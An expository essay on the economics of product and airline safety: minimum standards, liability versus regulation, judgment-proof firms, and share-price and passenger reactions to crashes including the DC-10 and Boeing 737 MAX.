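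Firms may also want regulation because it would hurt their competitors. Suppose a rule requires every producer to spend $1 million a year on testing. That adds 10 cents a unit for a firm that sells ten million units a year and $10 a unit for one that sells 100,000. The large firm may welcome the rule because it drives out small competitors, even if the tests do little for safety. A firm that already meets a proposed standard has a similar reason to support it, since only its rivals would have to spend more. A firm's request for regulation is therefore weak evidence that the regulation is good. It is stronger evidence if the firm would have to change its own conduct and the rule burdens small firms no more than the danger requires.

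Opposition from firms also does not show that a rule is bad. If screening cost 300, both airlines would rather stay careless and bear an expected loss of 280, so neither would ask for a rule. But suppose that each explosion also did 500 of damage to people on the ground. Each careless airline has a 28 per cent chance of losing a plane, so it would cause expected harm of 140 on the ground. Adding the airline's own expected loss brings the total to 420, well above the cost of screening. Firms that support rules to solve problems among themselves may still resist rules that protect only outsiders. Kunreuther and Heal similarly argue that building codes can be justified because an owner may ignore the wider disruption that a collapse causes.

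An industry can also write its own rules. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, could require its members to screen all bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that did not. They expected passengers to avoid any airline outside the agreement, which would give it another reason to join. They also expected airlines to resist if they could not afford screening even with everyone taking part, and to ask the government to pay for it. They noted that airlines had already made that request by 2002.

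Such an agreement looks a lot like a cartel, in which firms agree to keep prices up and each is tempted to cheat. Schelling warned that people trying to organise may be "conspirators organizing a monopoly", in which case the public is better off if they fail. The two kinds of agreement differ in how they affect people outside them. In the two-airline example, an agreement to screen removes a 28 per cent chance of an explosion on each airline, which benefits passengers and people on the ground. A price agreement only moves money from customers to the firms.

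An agreement between firms can both improve safety and restrict competition. Airlines can keep bombs off planes by agreeing to refuse unscreened bags, but they could use the same agreement to shut out a lower-priced new airline that screens its bags well. A genuine safety agreement should admit any airline that meets the screening standard. Firms might also agree not to introduce an expensive new safety device, which would save them money but leave their customers in more danger. In that case, competition would serve the public better, as long as customers could recognise the safer product.

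### When competition raises safety

Whether competition lowers safety depends on what customers can see. In the earlier example of a product with two versions, if buyers could tell the versions apart, a firm that switched to the unsafe one would have to cut its price by more than it saved. More competition makes this price cut harder to avoid. Askell and colleagues accept that companies invest the right amount in safety when markets work well and both sides have perfect information about the expected harm. This result does not cover harm to outsiders that the company never has to pay for.

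*Why is aviation so safe?* (Ranson, 2026) goes further and calls airline safety an "anti-Prisoner's Dilemma". Ranson imagines two airlines deciding whether to share safety information with each other and the public. If neither does, travellers are wary and each airline earns $1 million. If only one does, it earns $3 million and the other makes a loss. If both do, more people fly and each airline earns $2 million. Whatever its rival does, an airline therefore earns more by sharing. Ranson invented these figures and calls the analysis simplistic. The result depends on safety information reassuring travellers. In the advertising example above, such openness frightens some travellers away, so the airlines are better off if they all keep quiet. Ranson's example is also about publishing information, so it does not show that an airline would pay for safety measures that passengers never hear of.

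The trade in used aircraft is a better example of competition that rewards quality. Unlike Akerlof's car buyers, the buyer of an aircraft gets a detailed record of its maintenance. Ranson reports that buyers even look for dirty fingerprints on the pages, which mechanics leave when they fill in records during a job. If a seller replaced wheels and brakes that were good for another 50 cycles with a set that had one cycle left, the records would show the swap, and the buyer could demand the original parts or a lower price. But this market depends on regulation, because aviation rules require the system of continuing maintenance control that produces the records. It also depends on buyers being professionals who know how to read them.

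## How minimum standards move risk away from consumers

In the two-version example, buyers who could not tell the versions apart ended up with the unsafe one, which cost $20 and carried $10 of expected harm. If a minimum standard bans that version, competing sellers charge $24 for the safe one. The buyer pays $4 more but avoids $9 of expected harm, and so is $5 better off. The price would rise by less than $4 if sellers gave up part of an existing margin. Tests and inspections would add to the price, but the buyer would still benefit as long as the total increase stayed below $9.

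### What changes for the buyer

The ban lowers the chance of injury from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. It also moves the job of checking from the buyer, who could not do it, to the manufacturer's laboratory and the government's inspectors. But it does not change who pays after an injury. One buyer in 10,000 still gets hurt, and she bears the whole $10,000 cost herself unless some other law helps her.

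A trustworthy label saves buyers from having to check a product's safety themselves, but it protects only those who act on it. Liability shifts the financial loss from an injury to the firm, and the chance of injury falls only if the firm responds by making a safer product.

Some buyers lose from the ban. The safe version lowers the chance of injury by 9 in 10,000, which is worth $4 only to someone who puts the cost of the injury at $4,444 or more. A buyer who puts it at $3,000 gets $2.70 of extra safety for her $4 and would prefer the cheaper unit. So would a buyer who puts it at $10,000 but faces only a third of the usual danger, perhaps because she seldom uses the product, because the ban saves her only $3 of expected harm. If ten buyers in every hundred put the cost at $3,000 and the rest put it at $10,000, the ten lose $13 in total and the other ninety gain $450.

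A buyer who opposes the ban because she thinks the product is harmless can still gain from it. If an injury would in fact cost her $10,000, the ban leaves her $5 better off.

### How high a standard should be

Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, asked when a minimum standard improves a market in which buyers know only the average quality. In his model, as in Akerlof's used-car market, a low price drives out the better sellers because they have more to gain by doing something else. A standard removes the worst sellers, which raises average quality. Buyers will then pay more, and the higher price brings some of the better sellers back.

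In Akerlof's car example, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners and 50% more to buyers. Suppose an inspector can measure each car's value to its owner and bans the sale of any car worth less than a minimum m. At a price p, the cars on offer are worth an average of (m + p)/2 to their owners and 3(m + p)/4 to buyers, so buyers will pay p as long as it is no more than 3m. With a minimum of $500, the price can reach $1,500 and half of all cars are sold, compared with none without the rule.

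| Minimum value | Price | Share of cars sold | Average gain per car, sold or unsold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No trade | 0% | $0 |
| $500 | $1,500 | 50% | $250 |
| $667 | $2,000 | 67% | $444 |
| $1,000 | $2,250 | 50% | $375 |
| $1,500 | $2,625 | 25% | $219 |

The best minimum is $667, just high enough to bring the owners of the best cars back to the market. A higher minimum bans more cars without attracting any others. Even at $667, the gain is $56 less than the $500 from selling every car, because the minimum bans the worst cars, which are also worth more to buyers than to their owners.

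Leland likewise found that a minimum standard improves matters in a number of cases, though it is not generally the best possible solution. It is most likely to help where buyers care a lot about differences in quality, good quality costs little more to supply, demand does not fall much as the price rises, and the worst quality is worth little to anyone. By these criteria, a standard is more likely to help in anaesthesia than in house painting.

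Certification is an alternative to a ban that tells buyers which sellers have met a standard but lets the others keep selling. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland acknowledged that certification would probably be better than licensing. In the car example, an inspector who can measure each car's value could print it on the windscreen, and every car would be sold. A ban is easier to defend if buyers ignore certificates or cannot understand them, or if the harm falls on someone other than the buyer.

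Metzger re-examined Leland's model in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. He agreed that a standard may or may not be desirable, and concluded that hidden quality alone does not justify one. He also found that some of Leland's other conclusions fail if suppliers have decreasing opportunity costs, meaning that better sellers have less to gain elsewhere. In that case, a low price drives out the worst sellers first.

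Leland warned that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Suppose 100 sellers each sell one unit, and a stricter standard would exclude the ten worst. The price of the remaining units would rise by $5, of which $2 reflects higher average quality and $3 reflects scarcity. The 90 remaining sellers would collect an extra $450 in total and the ten excluded sellers would each lose $20 in profit, so the industry would gain $250. The 90 remaining customers would pay $5 more for $2 of extra quality, losing $270 in total, and the ten who stop buying would lose, say, another $15 in total. The industry would therefore choose the stricter standard even though customers would lose $285, which is more than the industry would gain.

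### Standards or lawsuits

A government could make sellers pay for injuries instead of banning the unsafe version. Under strict liability, a firm pays for every injury it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have.

In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (2023), John Wentworth argues for strict liability because, unlike a ban, it lets a railway whose sparks set fire to crops keep running if its customers value the trains enough to cover the damage. In the example of the two versions, strict liability would work like Grossman's proposed warranty, with the safe version selling for $25 and the unsafe one for $30. But if the unsafe version were also more comfortable, someone who valued the comfort at more than $5 could still buy it, which a ban would prevent.

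*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) sets out four tests for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability often has an advantage over regulation because firms know more about the harm they could cause. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also from 1983, assumes that each firm knows how much harm its own activity could do, while the regulator knows only how harm varies across firms and must set one standard for all of them. Suppose half the makers of our product sell to families, where an injury costs $16,000, and half sell to workshops, where it costs $4,000. The safe version prevents $14.40 of expected harm per unit in a family and $3.60 in a workshop. A regulator who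 knows only the average of $9 will order every firm to spend the extra $4 on the safe version, which wastes 40 cents on each unit sold to a workshop. If the firms expected to pay for all injuries, they would make the safe version for families and the unsafe one for workshops.

A regulator may know things that firms don't, such as the results of medical research on a chemical they all use. Firms that underestimate a danger take too little care, even if they expect to pay for the harm. Shavell added such underestimates to his model and found that a standard could correct the mistake.

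The next two tests concern how much a firm expects to pay. In Shavell's model, a firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, q is the chance that a victim sues, h is the harm and y is what the firm can pay. The term min(h, y) means whichever of h and y is smaller. A firm in our example chooses the safe version only if q × min(h, y) is at least $4,444, because otherwise the safe version saves less than $4 in expected damages:

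| Firm can pay per injury | Chance of a lawsuit | Damages saved by the safe version, per unit | Version chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100% | $9.00 | Safe |
| $10,000 | 40% | $3.60 | Unsafe |
| $5,000 | 100% | $4.50 | Safe |
| $3,000 | 100% | $2.70 | Unsafe |

A firm that can pay only $3,000 per injury expects to pay $3 in damages on each unsafe unit and 30 cents on each safe one. The safe version would save the firm $2.70 in damages but cost $4 more to make, so the firm sells the unsafe one. A standard avoids this problem because inspectors can keep the unsafe version off the market even if its maker has no money.

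A rich firm may be just as careless if its victims seldom sue, for example because an illness takes years to appear or nobody can trace its source. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) explains that courts can correct for this by awarding higher damages. If 40 per cent of victims sue, an award of $25,000 for a $10,000 injury brings the firm's expected payment per injury back to $10,000. This works only if the firm can pay the $25,000 and the courts can roughly estimate how many victims never sue.

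Administrative cost, the fourth test, can favour either system. Inspectors have to check products whether or not anyone gets hurt, while courts act only after an injury. Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model that this makes a negligence rule cheaper to enforce than regulation. But each lawsuit is expensive. Shavell's 2008 article reports estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar a victim receives. If firms sold a million safe units and paid $1 million to fully compensate all 100 injured buyers, the lawsuits would cost at least a further $1 million, or $1 a unit. An inspection scheme that cost 30 cents a unit would be cheaper. If injuries were a hundred times rarer, lawsuits would cost about a cent a unit, less than inspection.

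Wentworth's main historical example is compensation for injuries at work, which does well on all four tests. Employers know their own machines, injuries mostly happen one at a time, and it is usually obvious where they happened. A fixed schedule of payments removes most of the need for a trial. Wentworth, relying on a history by Jason Crawford, says the system led American employers to fit safety devices, after which accident rates fell. Other causes may have contributed to the fall, but the example still shows the conditions in which liability should work well.

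In Shavell's model, it is usually best to use standards and liability together. Each firm then takes the care that the standard requires or the care that the threat of lawsuits makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. The regulator can set the standard lower than it would without liability, because the most dangerous firms will do more than the minimum anyway. But if firms can pay very little, or victims hardly ever sue, liability adds nothing and the regulator has to rely on the standard alone.

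Liability may also add little protection when safety is already good for other reasons. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) are sceptical of product liability for many widely sold products, because market forces and regulation are already relatively strong for those products.

### When a firm cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance are smaller than the harm a court could order it to pay for. Shavell (1986) worked out the general theory in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible judgment of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because he would lose everything in either case. He therefore takes too little care, and if he has very few assets he takes none. He may also enter a business he should have stayed out of. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

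A negligence rule reduces the problem because a firm that takes proper care pays no damages. Suppose a firm can pay at most $4,200 per injury. Under strict liability, the safe version saves it $3.78 a unit in damages, which is less than the extra $4 it costs to make. Under a negligence rule, if courts treat the safe version as proper care, it saves the full $4.20, so the firm chooses it. A firm that can pay only $3,000 would still choose the unsafe version under either rule.

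Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses that he could otherwise leave to his victims. A government can make insurance compulsory, but the effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can tell the two versions of our product apart. If it can, it charges $1 a unit for the safe version and $10 for the unsafe one, and every firm makes the safe one. If it cannot, it charges the same premium for both, and a firm saves $4 a unit by making the unsafe one. A firm able to pay $5,000 per injury would have made the safe version without insurance, so in this second case compulsory cover would put its customers in more danger, although they could count on compensation if they were injured.

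The government could instead require firms to own enough assets to pay for the worst accident. Shavell objected that this shuts out firms that could pay for the harm they are likely to do. A chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but if an accident is improbable, its expected harm might be only about $100,000. Courts can also hold a parent company responsible for its subsidiary, which helps if the parent has money and can control what the subsidiary does. Prison may deter people who have nothing else to lose, but it is expensive for society.

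A safety standard directly corrects firms' lack of care if the regulator knows what to require, but it does not make firms pay for the harm that remains. If the safe version of a product sells for $24 and still causes $1 of expected harm to strangers, a customer who values it at $24.50 will buy it, even though its full cost is $25. Under strict liability, a solvent firm would charge $25 and she would not buy it.

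### Rules on design, performance and process

A standard can specify what firms must build, what result they must achieve or how they must organise their work. To keep bombs off planes, for example, a government could set a design standard that requires airlines to buy a particular X-ray machine. It could set a performance standard that requires them to find 95 of every 100 dummy bombs that inspectors hide in luggage. Or it could set a process standard that requires them to train their screeners for a certain number of hours and keep a record of every bag.

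Design standards, such as a requirement that airlines use a particular bomb-detection machine, are the easiest to enforce because an inspector only has to check that the machine is there. But the machine does little good if its operator isn't alert, and the standard doesn't allow an airline to replace it with a cheaper or better way of finding bombs.

Performance standards let each firm choose its own method. The American test for children's sleepwear, for example, limits how far the fabric may char and lets the manufacturer decide how to meet that limit. But the test has to resemble the real danger, because manufacturers have a strong incentive to develop cloth that passes it, whether or not a whole garment made from that cloth would be safer in a fire.

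Some dangers are also too rare to measure directly. To confirm that a new aircraft crashes only once in ten million flights, a regulator would have to watch tens of millions of flights, and by then the aircraft would have been in service for years. The regulator therefore has to test parts and examine the aircraft's design and maintenance.

Process standards can cover work whose results nobody can measure in advance, but firms may follow the procedure without making anything safer. Wentworth complains that doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from malpractice suits, while hospitals are unreliable about handwashing, even though it prevents a great deal of harm. Shavell noted that insurers can verify a safety device far more easily than they can find out how well a utility trains its nuclear plant operators, and inspectors have the same difficulty.

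### Objections to standards

One objection is that people take less care when they feel protected. In a 1975 article, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers responded to the safety equipment required in American cars by driving more dangerously. He estimated that extra pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside the cars, so the rules did not reduce total road deaths. Other economists have disputed his estimates, but the behaviour he described is plausible.

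In our example, the ban would stop being worthwhile only if carelessness raised expected harm from $1 to $6, making users of the safe version six times as likely to hurt themselves. Even then, they would presumably gain something from taking less care, such as time or convenience. The objection is more serious when the extra danger falls on others, as it did on the pedestrians in Peltzman's study. People also have to know about the protection before they can respond to it. A driver can feel her seat belt, but a parent who doesn't know how a pair of pyjamas burns has no reason to be more careless with matches, unless she has heard of the rule and trusts it too much.

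Another objection, now known as capture theory, is the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose that each year a rule costs ten million customers $1 each and brings ten firms $1 million each. Few customers will write to a politician about a dollar, but each firm can afford a lobbyist. The firms may want a strict rule that keeps newcomers out, or a weak one that lets them advertise government approval.

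In *Power and Market*, the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard argues that the main purpose of licensing is to restrict competition. He points out that giving medical advice without a licence is rarely an offence if the advice is free, even though free advice can injure people too. But a friend who gives bad advice usually reaches few people and earns nothing from it, while someone who sells it has a reason to find more patients and hide his mistakes. A law aimed only at sellers could therefore be meant to protect the public or to protect doctors from competition.

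Standards can also make it easier to enter a market. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that because courts make mistakes, even careful firms face unpredictable lawsuits. A new firm might be able to afford a $100,000 safety test but not a 1 in 20 chance of having to pay $5 million because of a mistaken verdict. If passing the test protected it from the lawsuit, it could enter the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think that complying with a standard should sometimes rule out liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. In Shavell's model, however, full protection removes the reason for the most dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires.

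Standards can also hold back new technology. If a rule names a particular flame-resistant treatment and somebody invents a fibre that is just as safe and $2 cheaper, customers go on paying the extra $2 until the government changes the rule. A performance standard would let the manufacturer switch at once, but it would not reward going beyond the required level. If another 50 cents could remove the last $1 of expected harm from the safe version, no firm would spend it, because buyers could not see the difference and the law would not require it. Strict liability would give a solvent firm a reason to make that improvement and to pay for research that might lead to it.

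## Do markets punish unsafe airlines?

A minimum standard adds little if customers already punish careless firms. Airlines are a good industry for testing whether they do, because crashes are public, have exact dates and often involve companies whose shares trade every day. Economists have used crashes to estimate what one costs an airline, how many passengers stay away and for how long.

### What a crash costs shareholders

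Much of this research consists of event studies, which use the unusual change in a firm's share price just after an event to estimate what the event cost the firm. Suppose an airline's shares normally move in line with the market. If the market rises 0.5% on the day after a crash and the airline's shares fall 1%, the unusual change is a fall of 1.5%. For an airline worth $1 billion, that is $15 million, roughly what investors expect the crash to cost it in present and future profits.

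Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, examined 74 fatal accidents in the United States between 1962 and 1985, of which 62 happened with passengers on board. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, studied 56 accidents between 1964 and 1987 and separated the 34 that involved pilot error from the 22 in which the airline was not at fault. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reviewed both studies and converted their results to 1990 dollars:

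| Study | Accidents | Fall on first trading day | Fall over two days | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borenstein and Zimmerman | 62 with passengers aboard | 1.3% | 1.5% | $12 million |
| Mitchell and Maloney | 34 with pilot error | 1.6% | 2.3% | $22–31 million |

Shares fell about half as much after the 22 accidents that were not the airline's fault as after those that were. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors do not penalise an airline for accidents it did not cause. Rose was more cautious, because the estimates for this group were too imprecise to rule out the same reaction to both kinds of accident.

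Insurance pays most of the direct costs of a crash, such as the lost aircraft and compensation to families, so the fall in the share price mainly reflects future losses, including higher premiums. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that an airline's extra liability premiums over the five years after an at-fault accident add up to about 90% of its annual premium before the crash. The higher cost of insuring its aircraft brought the total to about $10 million, or a third to a half of the fall in the airline's value. This result suggests that insurers charge an airline more after a crash that was its own fault, although premiums may usually follow the record of the whole industry, as Moses and Savage reported.

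Borenstein and Zimmerman judged the loss to shareholders quite small compared with the total cost of an accident to society. Suppose a crash kills 100 people and we value each life at $2 million. The deaths alone cost $200 million, while shareholders lose $12 million, or 6% of that. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large share-price movements after accidents but attributed them to investors using airline shares as short-term investments. They concluded that these losses give airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

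### How long passengers stay away

Borenstein and Zimmerman also compared each airline's traffic after a crash with the traffic they would have expected without one. They found almost no effect for crashes before 1978, when the US government still controlled fares and routes. For 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, the airline's total loss over four months equaled 10–15% of one month's traffic, and most of it came in the first two months. This estimate was only marginally statistically significant.

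If the estimate is right, it is hard to reconcile with the share prices. Rose calculated that the lost traffic would have cost the average airline more than $100 million in revenue, several times the fall in its share value. An airline saves little by flying fewer passengers for a few months, so lower costs cannot explain the gap. The airlines that lost the most revenue also did not have the largest falls in their share prices. But the estimate of lost traffic may also be too low. Savage points out in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that an airline may cut its fares after a crash, in which case its passenger numbers understate how many people the crash frightened away.

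Under the theory of shared reputation, an accident at one airline could help or hurt its rivals. In the American data, traffic at other airlines barely changed on average. After the eight crashes that killed at least 100 people, it may have risen by about 1% for a month, but the rivals' share prices did not move. Rose found the small change in traffic puzzling because it implies that most people who avoided the airline did not fly at all. Passengers reacted more strongly in Taiwan, according to a study by Wong and Yeh that Savage describes. Between 1981 and 1999, an airline that had an accident lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, and other airlines temporarily lost 5%. In that market, at least, airlines had a commercial reason to care about their rivals' safety.

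Passengers can also avoid a type of aircraft. In May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. Barnett and Lofaso (1983), in *After the Crash*, compared the DC-10's market share on 18 routes in the six months before and after the crash, and found no sign that passengers avoided it. They had no data on fares, so airlines might have filled their DC-10s by cutting fares.

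Another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in July 1989. *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) used travel agents' booking records from five states to follow passengers week by week. At first, about a third of the travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 chose another aircraft. Within two months, DC-10 bookings were back to within 10% of their expected level. The airlines had not lowered DC-10 fares relative to fares on other aircraft, so discounts do not explain why passengers returned.

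Few of these people told the airline what they were doing. In August 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *Some Passengers Avoid Taking Flights on DC-10s* quoted a United spokesman who said that about 400 customers had asked not to fly on DC-10s since the crash. United carried 150,000 people a day. But the Flight Safety Foundation (1992) reported that 46% of survey respondents said they avoided certain aircraft, most often propeller planes. The booking records are better evidence than the requests or the survey because they show what people bought.

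### Reputation or the regulator

The strongest share-price reaction in this research followed the 1979 DC-10 crash. The plane's manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value, or roughly $100 million, in the first four days. Its shares fell another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, withdrew the plane's certificate, which grounded every DC-10 indefinitely. The economist Andrew Chalk argued in 1986 that the episode showed that market forces can compel a manufacturer to invest in safety, even though passengers know little about the engineering.

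Rose warned that investors may have been reacting to the regulator instead. The FAA can order expensive inspections and repairs, and in 1979 McDonnell Douglas might have had to modify the DC-10 before it could sell any more. Investors who expected this would have sold their shares even if no passenger or airline had lost trust in the aircraft. The difference matters for policy because only the penalty that comes from reputation would remain if safety regulation were abolished.

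The share prices of airlines that flew DC-10s somewhat support Rose's suspicion. In a 1989 study that Rose reviews, Gordon Karels found that these prices fell about 2% after the crash, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. When the FAA withdrew the DC-10's certificate, American's shares fell 5.3% and those of other DC-10 operators fell 2.9%. The share prices of airlines without DC-10s were unaffected.

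Even the size of McDonnell Douglas's loss is uncertain. Chalk put it at 14–22%, depending on which date in July he stopped at. Karels tried to reproduce this and got results ranging from a 1% gain to a 21% loss, none statistically significant. One reason for the uncertainty is that the shares recovered some of their value as evidence emerged that poor maintenance had probably caused the crash.

Other accidents give weaker results. Early reports on the Sioux City crash blamed the design of the DC-10's hydraulic system, yet McDonnell Douglas's shares fell only 0.9% on the next trading day, while the market fell 0.7%. The shares had dropped nearly 7% on the day of the crash, when the company announced an unexpectedly large loss, but the crash happened after trading closed. An event study that placed the crash during trading hours would have wrongly attributed that drop to reputational damage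 from the accident.

Chalk later examined 19 accidents in which a fault in the aircraft played a part, and found that the manufacturer's shares fell by about 4% on average over five days. The 1979 crash accounts for much of that average. For Boeing and Lockheed, the falls were not statistically significant.

### What passengers can learn from one crash

Rose argued that these small and short-lived reactions do not settle whether reputation works, because even a careful airline sometimes crashes and sensible passengers know it.

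Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year, and passengers think it has a 95% chance of being careful and a 5% chance of being careless. A careful airline crashes once in ten million flights. If a careless one crashes twice as often, a crash this year should raise passengers' estimate that the airline is careless from 5% to about 9%. Their estimate of the risk on their next flight rises by only 4%, and hardly anyone would change a booking for that. But if careless airlines crash ten times as often as careful ones, the same crash should raise their estimate from 5% to about 30% and make the next flight look two and a half times as dangerous as it did before.

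Passengers may therefore be right to ignore a crash in a market where airlines differ little in safety. Inspectors may contribute to this by holding every airline to a similar standard, which makes a single crash less informative. Event studies cannot be used to distinguish this explanation from two others. Rose noted that passengers would also react little if concern for reputation kept every airline from cutting safety, so that only bad luck caused accidents. They would also react little if reputation had hardly any effect, because they did not know which aircraft they were booking or could not make sense of safety records.

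### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing provides a more recent test. Its direct customers are airlines, which know much more than passengers do because they employ engineers and can study an aircraft's design. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing's shares still rose to a peak of $440.62 on 1 March 2019 (Sousa 2025). After the second, they had their largest percentage drop in almost two decades, according to Airport Technology. An investor could reasonably treat one crash as bad luck and two crashes of a new model as a sign of a fault. But regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, so Rose's difficulty with the DC-10 applies here as well. Witting (2020) found negative share price reactions to the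 two crashes among both airlines and aircraft manufacturers.

In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, tore off an Alaska Airlines 737 shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Boeing's shares fell as much as 9% on the next trading day, wiping more than $9 billion off its value by early afternoon (Fortune, 2024). Analysts at Bank of America still expected Boeing's position as one of only two large manufacturers to protect it. An airline that has lost confidence in Boeing has to turn to Airbus, and it cannot switch if Airbus has no aircraft to deliver in time.

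*Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) is an event study of eight non-fatal incidents involving Boeing aircraft in the first half of 2024. Boeing's shares fell, while those of Airbus and the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer rose. Investors apparently expected the rivals to win business from Boeing and did not expect the incidents to damage the rivals' reputations.

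Airline shares as a whole showed no significant reaction. Cró and colleagues did find that shares fell for low-cost carriers, airlines with poor safety records and airlines with many Boeing aircraft, which they describe as guilt by association. Late deliveries could explain at least some of these falls. Ryanair, whose fleet is all Boeing, had to cut its planned flights because 30% of the aircraft it had ordered would arrive late, which gave shareholders reason to worry even if no passengers were concerned about safety.

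### Why airlines rarely compete on safety

In theory, airlines should want to differ in safety. Savage imagines two airlines on the same route. If they are equally safe and otherwise alike, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. If one is safer and charges more, it attracts the more cautious passengers and leaves the others to its cheaper rival, so both can earn a profit. The more they differ, the higher their margins. The main requirement in Savage's model is that the most cautious passengers value safety about twice as highly as the least cautious.

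Airlines rarely mention their rivals' safety, and airlines of the same type and region usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records. Savage's main explanation is that passengers cannot see how safe an airline is. Airlines do not know exactly how safe they are either, because accidents usually result from several failures at once and nobody can say how much one more training course reduces the risk. Airlines can stand out more easily with a better timetable or a frequent-flyer scheme. Legal standards also rule out the cheapest and least safe service that an airline might otherwise offer.

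Passengers cannot reliably judge safety from the service they receive. Savage cites two studies by Rhoades and Waguespack that compared service complaints with safety problems. They found no connection among nine major US airlines between 1991 and 1997, but among 21 regional airlines, those with more complaints had more safety incidents.

Savage observes that flying is extremely safe, although Akerlof's model predicts that airlines will sink to the lowest level of safety they can get away with. He suggests that passengers can recognise a "notorious" airline even if they cannot rank the ordinary ones. This is plausible, but he leaves the question of how an airline becomes notorious to future research. Regulation could also explain why so few airlines are dangerous.

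Savage names two kinds of market in which rivals do differ visibly. On some long-haul routes, airlines from rich countries compete with airlines from much poorer countries. Between 2000 and 2007, according to the statistician Arnold Barnett, the risk of death per flight was about 1 in 14 million on airlines from traditional first-world countries and 1 in 800,000 on airlines from the least safe group of developing countries. On some American routes, large jets compete with regional jets, which passengers may consider less safe. Lower fares on the airline that seemed less safe would be the clearest sign that passengers pay for safety, but Savage did not know whether such airlines had to charge less on these routes.

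Linshi (2015), in *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads*, reports that airlines often mentioned safety in their advertising in the 1920s and 1930s, when they had to persuade people to fly at all, and that some still did in the late 1980s. This does not quite fit Richard Popp's account of the cautious advertising of the 1930s, though an airline could boast of its safety record and still leave out pictures of mountains. Pan Am advertised itself as the safest and most secure airline shortly before the Lockerbie bombing. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert whom Linshi interviewed, believes this finally convinced other airlines to stop advertising safety.

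Fly the Branded Skies' *Why safety isn't safe* collects several other exceptions. In April 1967, Pacific Air Lines ran an unusually frank full-page advertisement by the comedian Stan Freberg in the *New York Times*. Within days, the airline's vice-president of marketing and its director of advertising had lost their jobs over it. USAir advertised new safety measures after a series of crashes in the 1990s. Kiwi International boasted of its "perfect safety record" because the public had begun to associate it with ValuJet, a fellow discount airline that had just had a terrible crash. A few years later, the FAA shut Kiwi down for safety violations.

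A perfect record is weak evidence that a small airline is safe. Even the careless airline in the earlier example, which crashes once in a million flights, would have a 95% chance of completing its first 50,000 flights without a crash. Passengers had some reason to be wary of newcomers in that period, since Savage found that jet airlines entering the US market in the early 1990s were less safe than established ones.

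The lack of good comparative figures also discouraged a much larger airline from advertising its safety. In 1991, Robert Crandall, the head of American Airlines, said his company was ready to compete on safety and had drawn up a commercial to show if the FAA published safety figures for each airline. The commercial never ran, and airlines instead hint at safety with pictures of pilots and words such as "experience".

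Experiments suggest that passengers would respond to safety if they could see it. In *Willingness to pay for safety improvements in passenger air travel*, Molin, Blangé and colleagues (2017) asked 161 passengers in the Netherlands to rate the safety of imaginary flights, and then to choose between flights that differed in perceived safety, price and other features. The passengers were willing to pay for more safety, but less when the flight already seemed safe. A 2015 experiment, *Does it pay to reveal safety information?*, found that disclosure could reduce fear and change which flight people chose, but only under certain conditions. These choices were hypothetical, and Molin and colleagues did not use a representative sample. Still, their result suggests why an airline in a very safe industry would gain little by advertising a further improvement.

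### Profits and accidents

If customers seldom notice a cut in safety, an airline short of money may be tempted to make one. Rose tested this in a 1990 study of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986, comparing each airline's profits with its accidents the following year. An operating margin 5 percentage points higher, such as 10% of revenue instead of 5%, was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The result was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the 5% economists usually require. But William Evans found a similar result for total accidents in a study of nearly 100 airlines.

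The link between profitability and safety was strongest among small and medium-sized airlines. For the smallest in the sample, a profit margin 5 percentage points higher was associated with about 20% fewer reported incidents, which are safety lapses less serious than accidents. The largest airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. Rose suggested that large airlines might differ because they can borrow more easily in bad years, the public knows more about their safety, and the FAA may watch them more closely.

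Klein and Leffler's theory likewise predicts that an airline that may not survive will take less care. Even a manager who is not cynical may behave this way. Savage cites the writer John Nance, who argued that an airline's head of maintenance finds it hard to resist a budget cut because he cannot say how much danger it adds. Safety problems may also cause an airline's financial losses, rather than result from them. Rose reduces this difficulty by using the previous year's profits, but does not remove it, because bad management can cause losses one year and a crash the next.

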